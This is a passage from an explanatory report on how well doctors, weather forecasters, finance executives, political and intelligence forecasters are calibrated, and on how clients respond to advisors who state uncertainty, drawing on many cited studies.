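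These are calibration errors, but not always overconfidence. A doctor who gives a healthy woman a 5% chance of breast cancer is not confident enough that she is well. Morgan and colleagues suggest that doctors may remember unusual cases and the diagnoses they missed. Also, many of the practitioners were trainees or academic doctors, who often see sicker patients than those in the scenarios.

Some practitioners may never use such numbers at work, and one participant said that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". A doctor can treat patients sensibly without estimating that probability accurately. For example, antibiotics may be worth giving even when an infection is only moderately likely. But the practitioners' treatment plans also suggest that they overestimated how likely disease was. After a negative chest X-ray, 73% would still have prescribed antibiotics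 for pneumonia. After a positive urine culture in a man with no urinary pain or difficulty, 71% would have prescribed them for an infection he almost certainly did not have.

### What written cases leave out

More than half of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed used short written cases (vignettes), which have the advantage that the researcher knows the right answer. With real patients, the right answer may not be known for weeks, if ever, and most studies on real wards could not measure accuracy.

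Researchers often test doctors on difficult cases, where the hard-easy effect makes almost anyone look overconfident. The review *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine* acknowledges that most diagnoses in everyday practice are correct, but argues that doctors still underestimate their chance of being wrong. In the 55 real hospital cases described in *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, the residents' final diagnoses agreed with the senior physician's 51 times. The residents rated about two-thirds of their final diagnoses "practically certain", which looks reasonable given that record, although a senior physician's agreement does not prove that a diagnosis is right.

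Doctors reading a vignette also can't examine the patient, order another test or wait a day to see what happens, which could raise or lower their confidence. In one comparison that Aiyer and colleagues cite, nurses were both less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Vignettes therefore cannot show how overconfident doctors are in practice. They are better evidence that doctors' confidence changes too little with difficulty, because that finding compares the same doctors on easier and harder cases.

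### How long will the patient live?

Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, telephoned the doctors of people who had just entered five hospice programmes in Chicago. They asked each doctor for a best estimate of how long the patient would live and later looked up the dates of death. 343 doctors gave estimates for 468 patients, most of whom had cancer. Half the patients died within 24 days.

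The researchers called an estimate accurate if the patient lived for 67% to 133% of the predicted time, so a 30-day estimate was accurate if the patient died between about day 20 and day 40. By this test, 20% of estimates were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. When the researchers accepted any estimate between half and double the actual survival, 34% were accurate, and optimistic errors outnumbered pessimistic ones by five to one.

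The 20% accuracy rate is mostly a sign that death is hard to time. Suppose that a patient faces the same risk of death every day, and that a doctor who knows this risk exactly names the day by which the patient has a 50% chance of dying. Nobody could make a better estimate, but the patient will die within the accurate range only 23% of the time, before it 37% of the time and after it 40% of the time. The evidence of bias is that the actual doctors' errors split 63 to 17, when an unbiased doctor's would split about evenly.

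The study's best-known figure, that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3, also exaggerates their error. It is the average ratio of predicted to actual survival, and patients who die very soon dominate that average. Say a doctor predicts 30 days for two patients, and one lives 10 days and the other 50. The predictions are right on average, but the ratios are 3 and 0.6, which average 1.8. In a commentary published with the study, the psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes noted that halving every prediction would have made them only marginally more accurate.

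The most experienced quarter of doctors made fewer errors, whereas years of practice made no difference for the lawyers in the previous section. Doctors who had known their patients longer made more errors. Christakis and Lamont suggest that a doctor who is less personally invested in the patient may judge better, and the physician Julia Smith agreed in a second commentary that doctors hate to admit that patients they are attached to are dying. But the only effect of knowing a patient longer that the researchers quantify is an increase in pessimistic errors, which attachment does not explain.

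### Why a hospital study found no bias

*Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* used data from SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients, to test the claim that doctors are systematically optimistic. In SUPPORT, 484 doctors estimated the chances that 1,757 patients with advanced cancer would survive two months and six months. Their average estimates were almost identical to the actual survival rates at both dates. When the doctors disagreed substantially with a statistical model, they were as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic.

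These results don't contradict the hospice study, because the two studies differ in their patients, questions and measures. Hospice patients were much closer to death, so their doctors had more room to overestimate survival than to underestimate it. If a patient has ten days to live, a doctor can't underestimate by more than ten days but can easily overestimate by months. The SUPPORT doctors estimated the probability that a patient would be alive on a given date, whereas the hospice doctors had to name a single length of time.

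Zhong and Lynn compared averages across all patients, so optimistic errors for some could cancel out pessimistic errors for others. The averages also don't show how well calibrated the doctors were at each level of probability. The SUPPORT doctors must have distinguished between patients to some extent, because adding their estimates to the statistical model improved its predictions.

Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, put both types of question to the same people. About 431 doctors and 777 nurses made predictions for 1,833 patients in England and Wales who had incurable cancer and had recently started palliative care. Half the patients died within 45 days. The doctors' probabilities were very close to the truth on average. They also earned better Brier scores than a forecaster could get by quoting the overall survival rate to everyone:

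| Alive after | Doctors' average probability | Patients still alive | Doctors' Brier score | Score for quoting the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 83% | 86% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 30 days | 58% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 60 days | 43% | 43% | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The same doctors did much worse when they had to choose one of ten survival periods, such as "three to four weeks", picking the right one only 32% of the time. A doctor and a nurse also made a joint prediction of whether each patient would live for days, weeks or months. These joint predictions were right 62% of the time, but they were too long for 503 patients and too short for 194. The pairs expected 52% of patients to live at least two months, although the doctors had given the same patients an average 43% chance of living 60 days.

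A doctor's survival predictions can err towards optimism even if the doctor is not an optimist. A patient might have a 45% chance of living for months, a 35% chance of living for weeks and a 20% chance of living for days. "Months" is the most likely answer, but she has a 55% chance of dying sooner. If the doctor says only "months", the patient doesn't hear how uncertain the prediction is, and if many patients are like her, the doctor's errors will mostly be optimistic.

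The doctors also missed many of the patients who were about to die. When they predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they made that prediction for only 37% of the patients who died that soon.

### What later studies add

White, Reid and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*, reviewed 42 studies, whose results were too varied to combine. When clinicians chose from set ranges of survival time, they were right between 23% and 78% of the time. When they gave a specific length of time, the median estimate ranged from 86 days too short to 93 days too long. No profession or specialty was consistently more accurate than the others.

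Only four of the studies asked for probabilities, and these tended to give better results. If we pick one patient who survived to the date in question and one who did not, the clinicians would have given the survivor the higher probability of survival about three times in four. So they could distinguish fairly well between the two groups, but their probabilities may still have been too high or too low.

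Doctors seem to be less optimistic about patients who are further from death. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* summarizes a study of 2,036 Japanese palliative care patients, in which 45% of survival estimates were too long and 35% were accurate. *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer* reports eight oncologists' estimates for 200 outpatients, half of whom lived for more than 7.6 months. Those estimates were too short for 43.5% of the outpatients and too long for 23%. The oncologists' ratings of their confidence in each estimate were not significantly related to accuracy.

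Doctors are therefore not optimistic about survival in general. But "how long have I got?" is a natural question for a dying patient, and doctors answer that kind of question least accurately.

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on doctors' judgement. Parkes wanted doctors to stop guessing and use scoring systems based on patients' symptoms and physical condition. Stone and colleagues conclude that clinicians' predictions should remain the benchmark for judging these systems. The SUPPORT result suggests using both, since the doctors' estimates added information that the model lacked.

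### What doctors would tell the patient

Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, compared what doctors believed with what they would say, using the cancer patients from their hospice survey. Each doctor first gave the researchers a best estimate. About two minutes and 20 questions later, the doctor said what he or she would tell the patient if the patient or family insisted on a figure. The answers for 300 patients were:

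| What the doctor would say | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| The same estimate | 37% |
| A longer estimate | 28% |
| A shorter estimate | 12% |
| No estimate | 23% |

The median patient lived 26 days. The doctors' median private estimate was 75 days, and the median estimate they would have told patients was 90. The error in belief and the error in communication multiply:

90/26 = (75/26) × (90/75), or about 3.5 = 2.9 × 1.2

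Of the 64 extra days, 49 came from what the doctors believed and 15 from what they chose to tell patients. This split is approximate because the 90-day figure leaves out patients who would have received no estimate. If the doctors had told patients exactly what they believed, the error would have shrunk by only about a quarter, though 15 days still matter to someone who has 26 left.

Most private estimates of survival were too long, so a doctor who told the patient a shorter one would often have been more accurate, even though she was not giving her honest estimate. Lamont and Christakis suggest that some experienced doctors know they tend to be optimistic and correct for it this way. Doctors also have a self-serving reason to give gloomy predictions, a practice they call "hanging crepe". A doctor who predicts an early death looks accurate if the patient dies and pleases everyone if the patient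 lives, according to a Slate article about Christakis's views.

Doctors who would have given patients a longer estimate than their private one usually added about a month, and in a quarter of these cases at least two months. They tended to do this for patients they expected to die sooner. The private estimates averaged 81 days for these patients, compared with 117 days for patients whose doctors would have shared their real estimate.

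Doctors who were less than 50% confident in their estimate had more than four times the odds of giving no figure rather than their true estimate. Withholding these estimates seems sensible and would protect patients if less confident estimates were less accurate, but neither the earlier research that Lamont and Christakis cite nor the study of eight oncologists found such a link. The most experienced quarter of doctors were also more likely to give no figure. They may have learned not to trust such predictions, or kept the habits of the 1950s and 1960s, when many doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer.

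Doctors were answering about a hypothetical conversation, so they may behave differently in a real one. Some may have forgotten their first estimate, but that would not explain why they raised it more than twice as often as they lowered it. The patients had also just entered a hospice, so they already knew something about their prospects.

### The case for frankness and the case for discretion

Dying patients make decisions that depend on how much time they have left. Doctors say patients should ideally spend three months in hospice care, but patients typically get about one month, and Christakis and Lamont think optimistic survival estimates are part of the reason. Lamont and Christakis cite an analysis of 917 SUPPORT patients with advanced cancer, in which those who were too optimistic about their survival often asked for treatment that most doctors would consider futile.

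In a commentary, Smith describes treating a woman with advanced breast cancer who came into hospital with stomach bleeding. Smith was optimistic that the bleeding could be reversed and did not want to frighten her patient, so she did not ask whether the woman would want resuscitation. That night the woman went into shock, and doctors put her on a breathing tube in intensive care. Her husband was devastated and angry, and Smith concluded that her own optimism had prolonged the woman's death.

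Zhong and Lynn doubt that better forecasts would change as much as this suggests. The SUPPORT patients overestimated their survival even though their doctors' estimates were accurate on average. The doctors may have explained their estimates badly, and patients may not want to know. Patients also did not need a precise figure to change their minds about treatment. Once they accepted even a 10% chance of dying within six months, they were much more likely to prefer comfort to longer life. If a rough sense of the risk is enough, pressing exact statistics on a frightened family could be harsh and bring little benefit.

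Information may also do little to change what hospitals do. In the SUPPORT study, researchers tried giving patients, families and doctors more information, and Zhong and Lynn call those efforts "utterly ineffectual". They think reducing the supply of useless treatments directly would work better. Lamont and Christakis concede that frankness has limited value while doctors' estimates are so poor. They reject "truth dumping", and note that patients want both detailed prognoses and optimistic doctors.

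The disagreement is largely about how much a patient needs to know to choose well. A doctor can wait for her to ask, speak in broad terms and sometimes decline to give a figure if she only needs to realize that she may die soon. But if her plans depend on whether she has weeks or months, a vague answer may lead her to use that time differently than she would have if she had known.

Neither argument does much to justify giving a figure that the doctor does not believe. Zhong and Lynn accept imprecise knowledge only as long as patients and families "are not actually misled". Doctors in the hospice survey said they would give more than a quarter of their patients a longer survival time than they expected, even if the patient insisted on knowing.

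## Which professional forecasters are well calibrated, and why?

Weather forecasters are nearly perfectly calibrated when they give the chance of rain. A Canadian intelligence unit and the volunteers in a large forecasting tournament were also well calibrated, while finance executives and political experts were badly overconfident. The well-calibrated groups gave probabilities for clearly defined events, mostly less than a year away. Feedback seems to help less than one might expect.

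### The chance of rain

The US National Weather Service has given the public a percentage chance of rain since 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from early results that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. Meteorologists use "reliability" to mean calibration.

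Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, later checked almost 13 million rain probabilities from three providers against two years of records from 734 American weather stations. These are the Weather Service's results:

| Season and lead time | Average probability | How often it rained | Brier score | Score for quoting the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
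| October–March, 1 day | 20% | 22% | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| October–March, 3 days | 17% | 22% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| April–September, 1 day | 19% | 22% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| April–September, 3 days | 16% | 22% | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The Weather Service's rain forecasts were a little too low. Part of the gap may be because the Weather Service leaves out most chances below 20%, and Bickel and colleagues counted a missing figure as 0%. They also found that it rained about 45% of the time when the forecast was 40%.

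Most of the Weather Service's probabilities failed a formal test of calibration, but the test was very strict. With 10,000 forecasts of a 40% chance of rain, for example, the share followed by rain could differ from 40% by only 1.3 percentage points. The test also treated every forecast as independent, although nearby stations often get the same rain.

Forecasters were worse at telling wet days from dry ones when they looked further ahead, but their calibration was hardly worse. A forecaster who knows less can stay calibrated by giving probabilities closer to the base rate.

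The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, did worse. When it gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time. It also avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed viewers would take them as an admission of ignorance. But where it rains on about one day in five, a 50% forecast means rain is much more likely than usual.

Weather forecasters do much the same task every day, state their forecasts as numbers and learn the result quickly from a rain gauge. They also start from computer models and long local records. Novak, Bailey and colleagues found in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* that human forecasters improved on the models' raw output. Another advantage is that their forecasts don't affect whether it rains. Since weather forecasting combines all these advantages, its record alone can't show which matter most.

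### Finance executives and economists

Duke University asks American finance chiefs every quarter to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares. Each gives a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return will be lower, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that it will be higher. The actual return should therefore fall between the two figures 80% of the time. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey's *Managerial Miscalibration* found that it did so for 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts made between 2001 and 2011, and for only 59% even in the calmest quarters.

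Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) extended the record in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* and found that the rate had fallen to 24% since 2011. The executives' ranges were too narrow, averaging 14.3 percentage points wide, while a range based on past returns would have been 40.6 points wide. The executives were not too optimistic, since the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%.

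The narrowness of the ranges is enough to explain the whole failure. Annual returns had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 17.1 points. A range 14.3 points wide, centred on the right average, extends 7.15 points, or 0.42 standard deviations, each way. If returns follow a bell curve, it will contain about 32% of them. The executives' ranges contained the actual return 31.5% of the time over the whole period.

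These surveys contain less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone who answers in the same quarter is predicting the same return. In early 2008, just before the worst of the financial crisis, the return fell outside the ranges of all 280 executives. Usually only 5% to 8% of invited executives reply, and they may not be typical. But neither problem explains why the ranges were so much narrower than past returns would justify.

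The executives learned from their mistakes, but far too slowly. After a miss, they widened their next range by 2 points on average. They added 3 points after the first miss, but nothing by the ninth. Even an executive who started with a typical range of 12.3 points and added 3 points after each of eight misses would reach only 36.3. Those who were worst calibrated at the start adjusted least. Boutros and colleagues suggest that people who are very sure of their beliefs treat a surprising result as weak evidence against those beliefs.

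Weather forecasters and the executives may differ in calibration partly because they answered different types of question. Weather forecasters estimate the probability of a given event, whereas the executives had to give a range that would contain the outcome with a given probability. People tend to make such ranges too narrow, as Moore and Healy's students did.

Professional economists have also been overconfident in a long-running American survey that asks them for probabilities. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes an analysis of 16,559 of their forecasts, in which they were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time, despite regular feedback. But when the New York Fed, part of the US central bank, compared the economists' stated uncertainty with the size of their errors, the two matched for forecasts up to a year ahead. The economists were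 overconfident only in longer-range forecasts.

Evidence on other financial professionals is more limited. Ben-David and colleagues cite studies that found investment bankers and German stock market forecasters poorly calibrated. The German forecasters became more overconfident after successful predictions, which suggests they mistook luck for skill. These studies tested market forecasts, so they don't show how well personal financial advisers judge the risks they describe to clients.

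### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published a long-term study of political experts' forecasts in 2005. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 points on average. Their overconfidence was over 20 points for long-range forecasts in their own fields, but about 3 points for short-range forecasts outside them. People forecasting outside their fields were no less accurate than the specialists.

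Tetlock's experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in probability and no quick feedback. Moore, Tetlock and others later ran the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. They had to give a probability for every possible answer and could change their forecasts at any time. A public leaderboard ranked them by Brier score.

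The volunteers were 65.4% confident in their favoured answers on average and right 63.3% of the time. They did worse at the top of the scale, where forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time. The researchers also assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in teams, with or without training:

| Group | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
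| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

The volunteers completed the one-hour online training before making any forecasts. It taught them to check how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, to use statistical models where possible and to watch for overconfidence. They also took a practice test that compared their confidence with their results. Training worked mainly by lowering their confidence, and the benefit lasted all year.

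Teams of about 15 people shared information and criticized one another's reasoning online. Teamwork mainly improved accuracy. Discussion can make groups more overconfident, but these teams existed only to make good forecasts, and their members had no need to impress colleagues or preserve friendships.

Selection could help too. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* studied 743 participants over the project's first two years and found that the same people tended to stay ahead. The better forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Moore and colleagues left the project's best performers, the "superforecasters", out of their calibration results, so the table doesn't show how much selecting them would improve calibration. The remaining volunteers were still unusual, since 26% had doctorates. They also chose which questions to answer.

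It is harder to say why even the untrained volunteers who worked alone did so well. Their calibration was good from the start, and people with three years' experience were no better calibrated than newcomers, so gradual learning from feedback doesn't explain it. Moore and colleagues suspect the volunteers did well partly because they knew someone would score them, but admit that their data offer few clues.

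Shorter time horizons may also explain much of the improvement on Tetlock's experts. Most tournament questions closed within a year, and Tetlock's own participants, who had none of the tournament's help, were only about 3 points overconfident on short-range questions outside their fields. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence of that help's effect, and they show gains of two to four points.

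Moore and colleagues compare their volunteers to weather forecasters, whose average Brier score for next-day rain was 0.13. The volunteers scored 0.14 in the last week before each question closed. But Brier scores on different events are not directly comparable, and many political questions are nearly settled by their last week.

### Intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from reports that a Canadian intelligence unit produced between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, and subject experts determined what had happened. In 94% of cases, the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50%. Their Brier score divides into the three parts described earlier:

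0.074 = 0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (uncertainty)

The analysts were underconfident by about 8 points, but good at separating likely events from unlikely ones. Senior analysts did this better than junior ones. Mandel and Barnes calculated that calibration would improve if readers treated 75% as 90%, and 90% as certain. But they tested this correction on the same forecasts they had used to design it, and a reader who treats 90% as certain won't be prepared when such a forecast is wrong.

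Some of the forecasts look easy, such as one that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. As Mandel notes in the magazine Policy Options, it is hard for forecasters to be overconfident when they are usually right. But a follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts given in words such as "likely" and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the result.

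About 20% of the numerical forecasts in the first study had no clear outcome, often because the analyst had described the event too vaguely. Including them with partial scores raised the Brier score to 0.090, which is still good.

The analysts were most cautious about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think this reflects a professional norm against overstatement. They also say that intelligence agencies seldom score their forecasts, so routine scoring may not be essential to good calibration.

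Not all national security officials are this cautious. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed over 60,000 judgments by security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). They were answering a researcher's survey, whereas the Canadian analysts were writing formal reports on subjects they followed for a living, and the survey questions may have been harder. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance.

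### Does feedback work in a profession?

Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, tested feedback in a randomized trial. They recruited 125 Dutch medical interns, of whom 116 finished. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible answers and rating their confidence from 0 to 10. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation. All then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. If we read the confidence ratings as percentages, as the researchers did, the results on the new X-rays were:

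| Feedback during practice | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | +8 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | −1 |
| Correct answer explained | 68% | 64% | −4 |

Feedback removed the interns' overconfidence by making them better at reading X-rays. Their confidence also rose, but less than their accuracy did. The trial therefore doesn't show that feedback teaches people to recognize the limits of their knowledge.

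The researchers measured calibration by how closely the interns' average confidence tracked their average accuracy. Differences in confidence accounted for 5% of the variation in accuracy without feedback, 12% with simple feedback and 19% with explanations. This measure is closer to discrimination than to calibration as defined here, because the score could be perfect even if every intern were 20 points too confident.

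Feedback didn't help on the difficult X-rays, but the test included only two of them. The test also came straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasted. Training reduced overconfidence in two earlier laboratory experiments, but the gains faded and did not carry over well to other tasks. Moore and colleagues describe one of these experiments, which followed 45 minutes of training with 22 hour-long test sessions.

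### Could law and medicine create these conditions?

The easiest changes would be to state probabilities as numbers and to train people in using them. The palliative care doctors in Stone and colleagues' study were close to the truth on average when they gave probabilities of survival to a fixed date. An hour of training like the tournament's would cost a law firm or hospital little. It still might not help people who have a stake in the case, just as listing reasons for failure did not help practising lawyers.

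Most lawyers would struggle to get enough feedback. Suppose a lawyer's 80% forecasts come true only 70% of the time. After 64 such forecasts, the typical error due to luck is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 64) = 0.05, or 5 points

The 10-point gap is only then twice the typical error, which is roughly when luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A lawyer who makes five such forecasts a year would need about 13 years to get there. A firm could learn faster by pooling its lawyers' records, but it would learn more about the firm as a whole than about any one lawyer.

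Professionals could also forecast events that come sooner, such as whether a judge will dismiss a claim by June or whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Tournament questions stayed open for 114 days on average. But good calibration on such short-term questions might not extend to the final verdict or five-year survival, just as economists' calibration gets worse beyond a year.

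Sometimes the outcome is known but never reaches the person who made the forecast. Emergency doctors, for example, often don't hear whether a diagnosis changed after the patient left their care (Zwaan and Hautz, 2019, *Bridging the gap between uncertainty, confidence and diagnostic accuracy*). A hospital could send them the final diagnosis automatically. In law, someone other than the lawyer should record the goal and check the result, since lawyers in the American study misremembered their original goals. Some outcomes would still be disputed, as they were for a fifth of the Canadian analysts' numerical forecasts.

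The hardest problem is that advice changes outcomes. If a doctor warns a patient of a 30% risk of a heart attack and the patient avoids one by taking a drug, the warning was not wrong. Mandel and Barnes add that patients who recover are unlikely to question their doctor's forecast, whereas intelligence analysts produce only judgments.

One solution is to make a separate forecast for each choice, such as a 30% risk without the drug and 10% with it. The tournament included 72 such questions and scored only the forecast whose condition was met. Scoring doctors this way would show whether their 10% forecasts were accurate for patients who took the drug, but not whether those patients would have faced a 30% risk without it, because patients who refuse a drug may differ from those who accept it.

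Better records also wouldn't remove commercial pressure. The Weather Channel made forecasts every day and got quick, clear feedback, yet it avoided saying 50%, even when that was a good forecast, because of how viewers might take it. A lawyer competing for a client has a stronger reason to avoid that number.

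## How do clients respond to advisors who state uncertainty?

Clients tend to trust confident advisors more, but they don't seem to mind hearing that an event is uncertain. In experiments, people gave lower ratings to advisors who said "I am not sure" but not to advisors who gave a probability or a range. People also lose trust in confident advisors once they see them make mistakes, although most clients of lawyers and doctors see too few cases for this to happen. Most patients with advanced cancer want to know how long they may live. Those who remember hearing an estimate have more realistic expectations and trust their doctors just as much.

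### Confidence as a sign of competence

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students forecasts from two fictional financial advisors, who stated the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University (2001).

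Price and Stone concluded that people use a "confidence heuristic": they assume a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. Suppose two advisors favour the same stocks and are both right 65% of the time, but one always states 65% confidence and the other 90%. The second advisor knows no more than the first, and her Brier score is worse (0.29 against 0.23). Someone using the heuristic will still think she picked more winners.

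Treating confidence as a sign of expertise often works, because people who know a subject well tend to give more precise answers about it. But it also rewards advisors for overstating their certainty. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes an experiment by the psychologist Don Moore in which volunteers bought advice from competing advisors. The more confident advisors found more buyers from the start, and the advisors gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. Their answers did not become increasingly precise when each buyer could only accept or refuse a single advisor's advice. In later rounds buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but advisors' confidence had a stronger effect on their choices.

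In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people a short test of whether they question the first answer that comes to mind. Low scorers took an advisor's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation itself seemed very certain. Advisors who made several predictions also looked more expert if their confidence varied from one to the next, even when this lowered their average confidence. An advisor with good discrimination will vary her confidence, but so may one who gives the higher numbers to the wrong cases.

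### When clients can see the mistakes

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues asked people to judge two witnesses to a car accident. At first, people found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible, according to The Psychologist. That witness had not sounded sure of the mistaken claim.

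MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people presume confidence is justified until they see evidence of how well it matches accuracy. Using that evidence takes some mental effort. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports experiments in which adults discredited poorly calibrated informants but children aged five and six did not.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested what happens when the evidence is harder to get. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant got help from a fictional advisor who had supposedly seen full-length pictures. Confident advisors were about 95% sure that the weight fell in a particular ten-pound range, and unconfident ones were about 30% sure. On the first five photographs, accurate advisors always named the right range and inaccurate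 ones never did, and participants learned the true weight each time. They later rated their advisor's credibility (higher is better):

| | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped the accurate advisors a little and hurt the inaccurate ones more. How far participants moved their own estimates towards the advice depended on accuracy, and confidence made no clear difference to it.

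In a second experiment with 377 people, Sah and colleagues gave one group no feedback. These participants moved 93% of the way towards a confident advisor's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, whether or not the advisor was right. Another group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket. In that group, 35% of those with a confident advisor ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one, even though the confident advisors were again more persuasive.

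Most clients of lawyers are in the same position as the group without feedback. The experiment's inaccurate advisors were wrong five times in a row while claiming to be 95% sure, which is easy to notice. The American lawyers who put their chances at 86% or more reached their goals 70% of the time, so most of their clients would have seen nothing wrong, and the rest could have blamed the judge. Someone going through one divorce can't see the pattern, though a company with dozens of lawsuits might.

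### "I am not sure" and "a 57 percent chance"

Advisors can admit uncertainty in ways that don't make them sound unconfident. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Some participants predicted the results of sports games with the help of advice based on betting markets, and then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable and trustworthy the advisor seemed. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives the wording:

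| What the advisor said | How people rated it |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Worse than the same advice without "I am not sure" |
| "There is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | As well as or better than "The Chicago Cubs will win" |
| "The Chicago Cubs are more likely to win" | As well as or better than "The Chicago Cubs will win" |
| "The Bucks and the Cavaliers will score between 197 and 217 points" | As well as or better than a single figure |

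When participants had to choose between two advisors, most chose the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception was that they rated confident-sounding advisors lower for adding "probably", although "will probably win" means much the same as "more likely to win".

These results need not contradict Price and Stone's finding that students disliked moderate probabilities, because the studies made different comparisons. Gaertig and Simmons compared a probability with a flat prediction, which sounds implausible to anyone who follows baseball, whereas Price and Stone compared moderate probabilities with more extreme ones. A client could easily prefer "57%" to "you will win" and still prefer a rival lawyer who says "80%". If so, stating uncertainty carries little risk for an honest advisor unless competitors understate it.

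People may also rate advice highly without following it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, ran 12 further studies with 17,615 people, who made their own predictions and then saw the best guess of an advisor or statistical model. At least half the participants in each study also saw a range around that guess. In the largest study, some football fans read only that the model predicted 45 points in a game, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points.

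The football fans replaced their own prediction with the model's 33% of the time when it included a range and 30% of the time when it didn't. The difference was similar across the other sports studies. It was larger when a human advisor estimated other people's preferences, such as how many prefer cats to dogs. In that case, a range raised use of the advice from 35% to 41%, and it made no difference whether the advisor was 75% or 95% sure of the range. A range made people more likely to use the advice in 11 of the 12 studies, but the effect was statistically significant in only seven.

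Ranges may persuade people partly by showing them when their own guess is implausible. In the preferences study, people whose guess fell outside the 95% range took the advice 46% of the time, compared with 36% of similar people who saw no range. The range made no clear difference to people whose guess fell inside it. When people predicted COVID-19 deaths, those whose guess fell inside the range gave the model's advice less weight than similar people who saw no range, presumably because they took the range as support for their own guess.

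A range can have this effect even when the advisor is bad. In one baseball study, the advisor's predictions were random, and participants would have done better to ignore them. They still followed the advice 35% of the time when it included a range and 31% of the time when it didn't. An advisor can therefore gain trust by adding meaningless ranges, so clients' approval is not evidence that the ranges are calibrated.

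### Doubt about oneself and uncertainty about the event

An advisor who says "I am not sure" seems to lack knowledge that a better advisor might have, while one who says "a 57% chance" seems to be describing a result that nobody can know yet. This is similar to the difference between confidence in a fact and the chance of an outcome. Alquist suggests in *Dealing with Uncertain Situations* that not knowing a settled fact may be more frustrating or embarrassing than not knowing an undecided one, because the problem lies with oneself.

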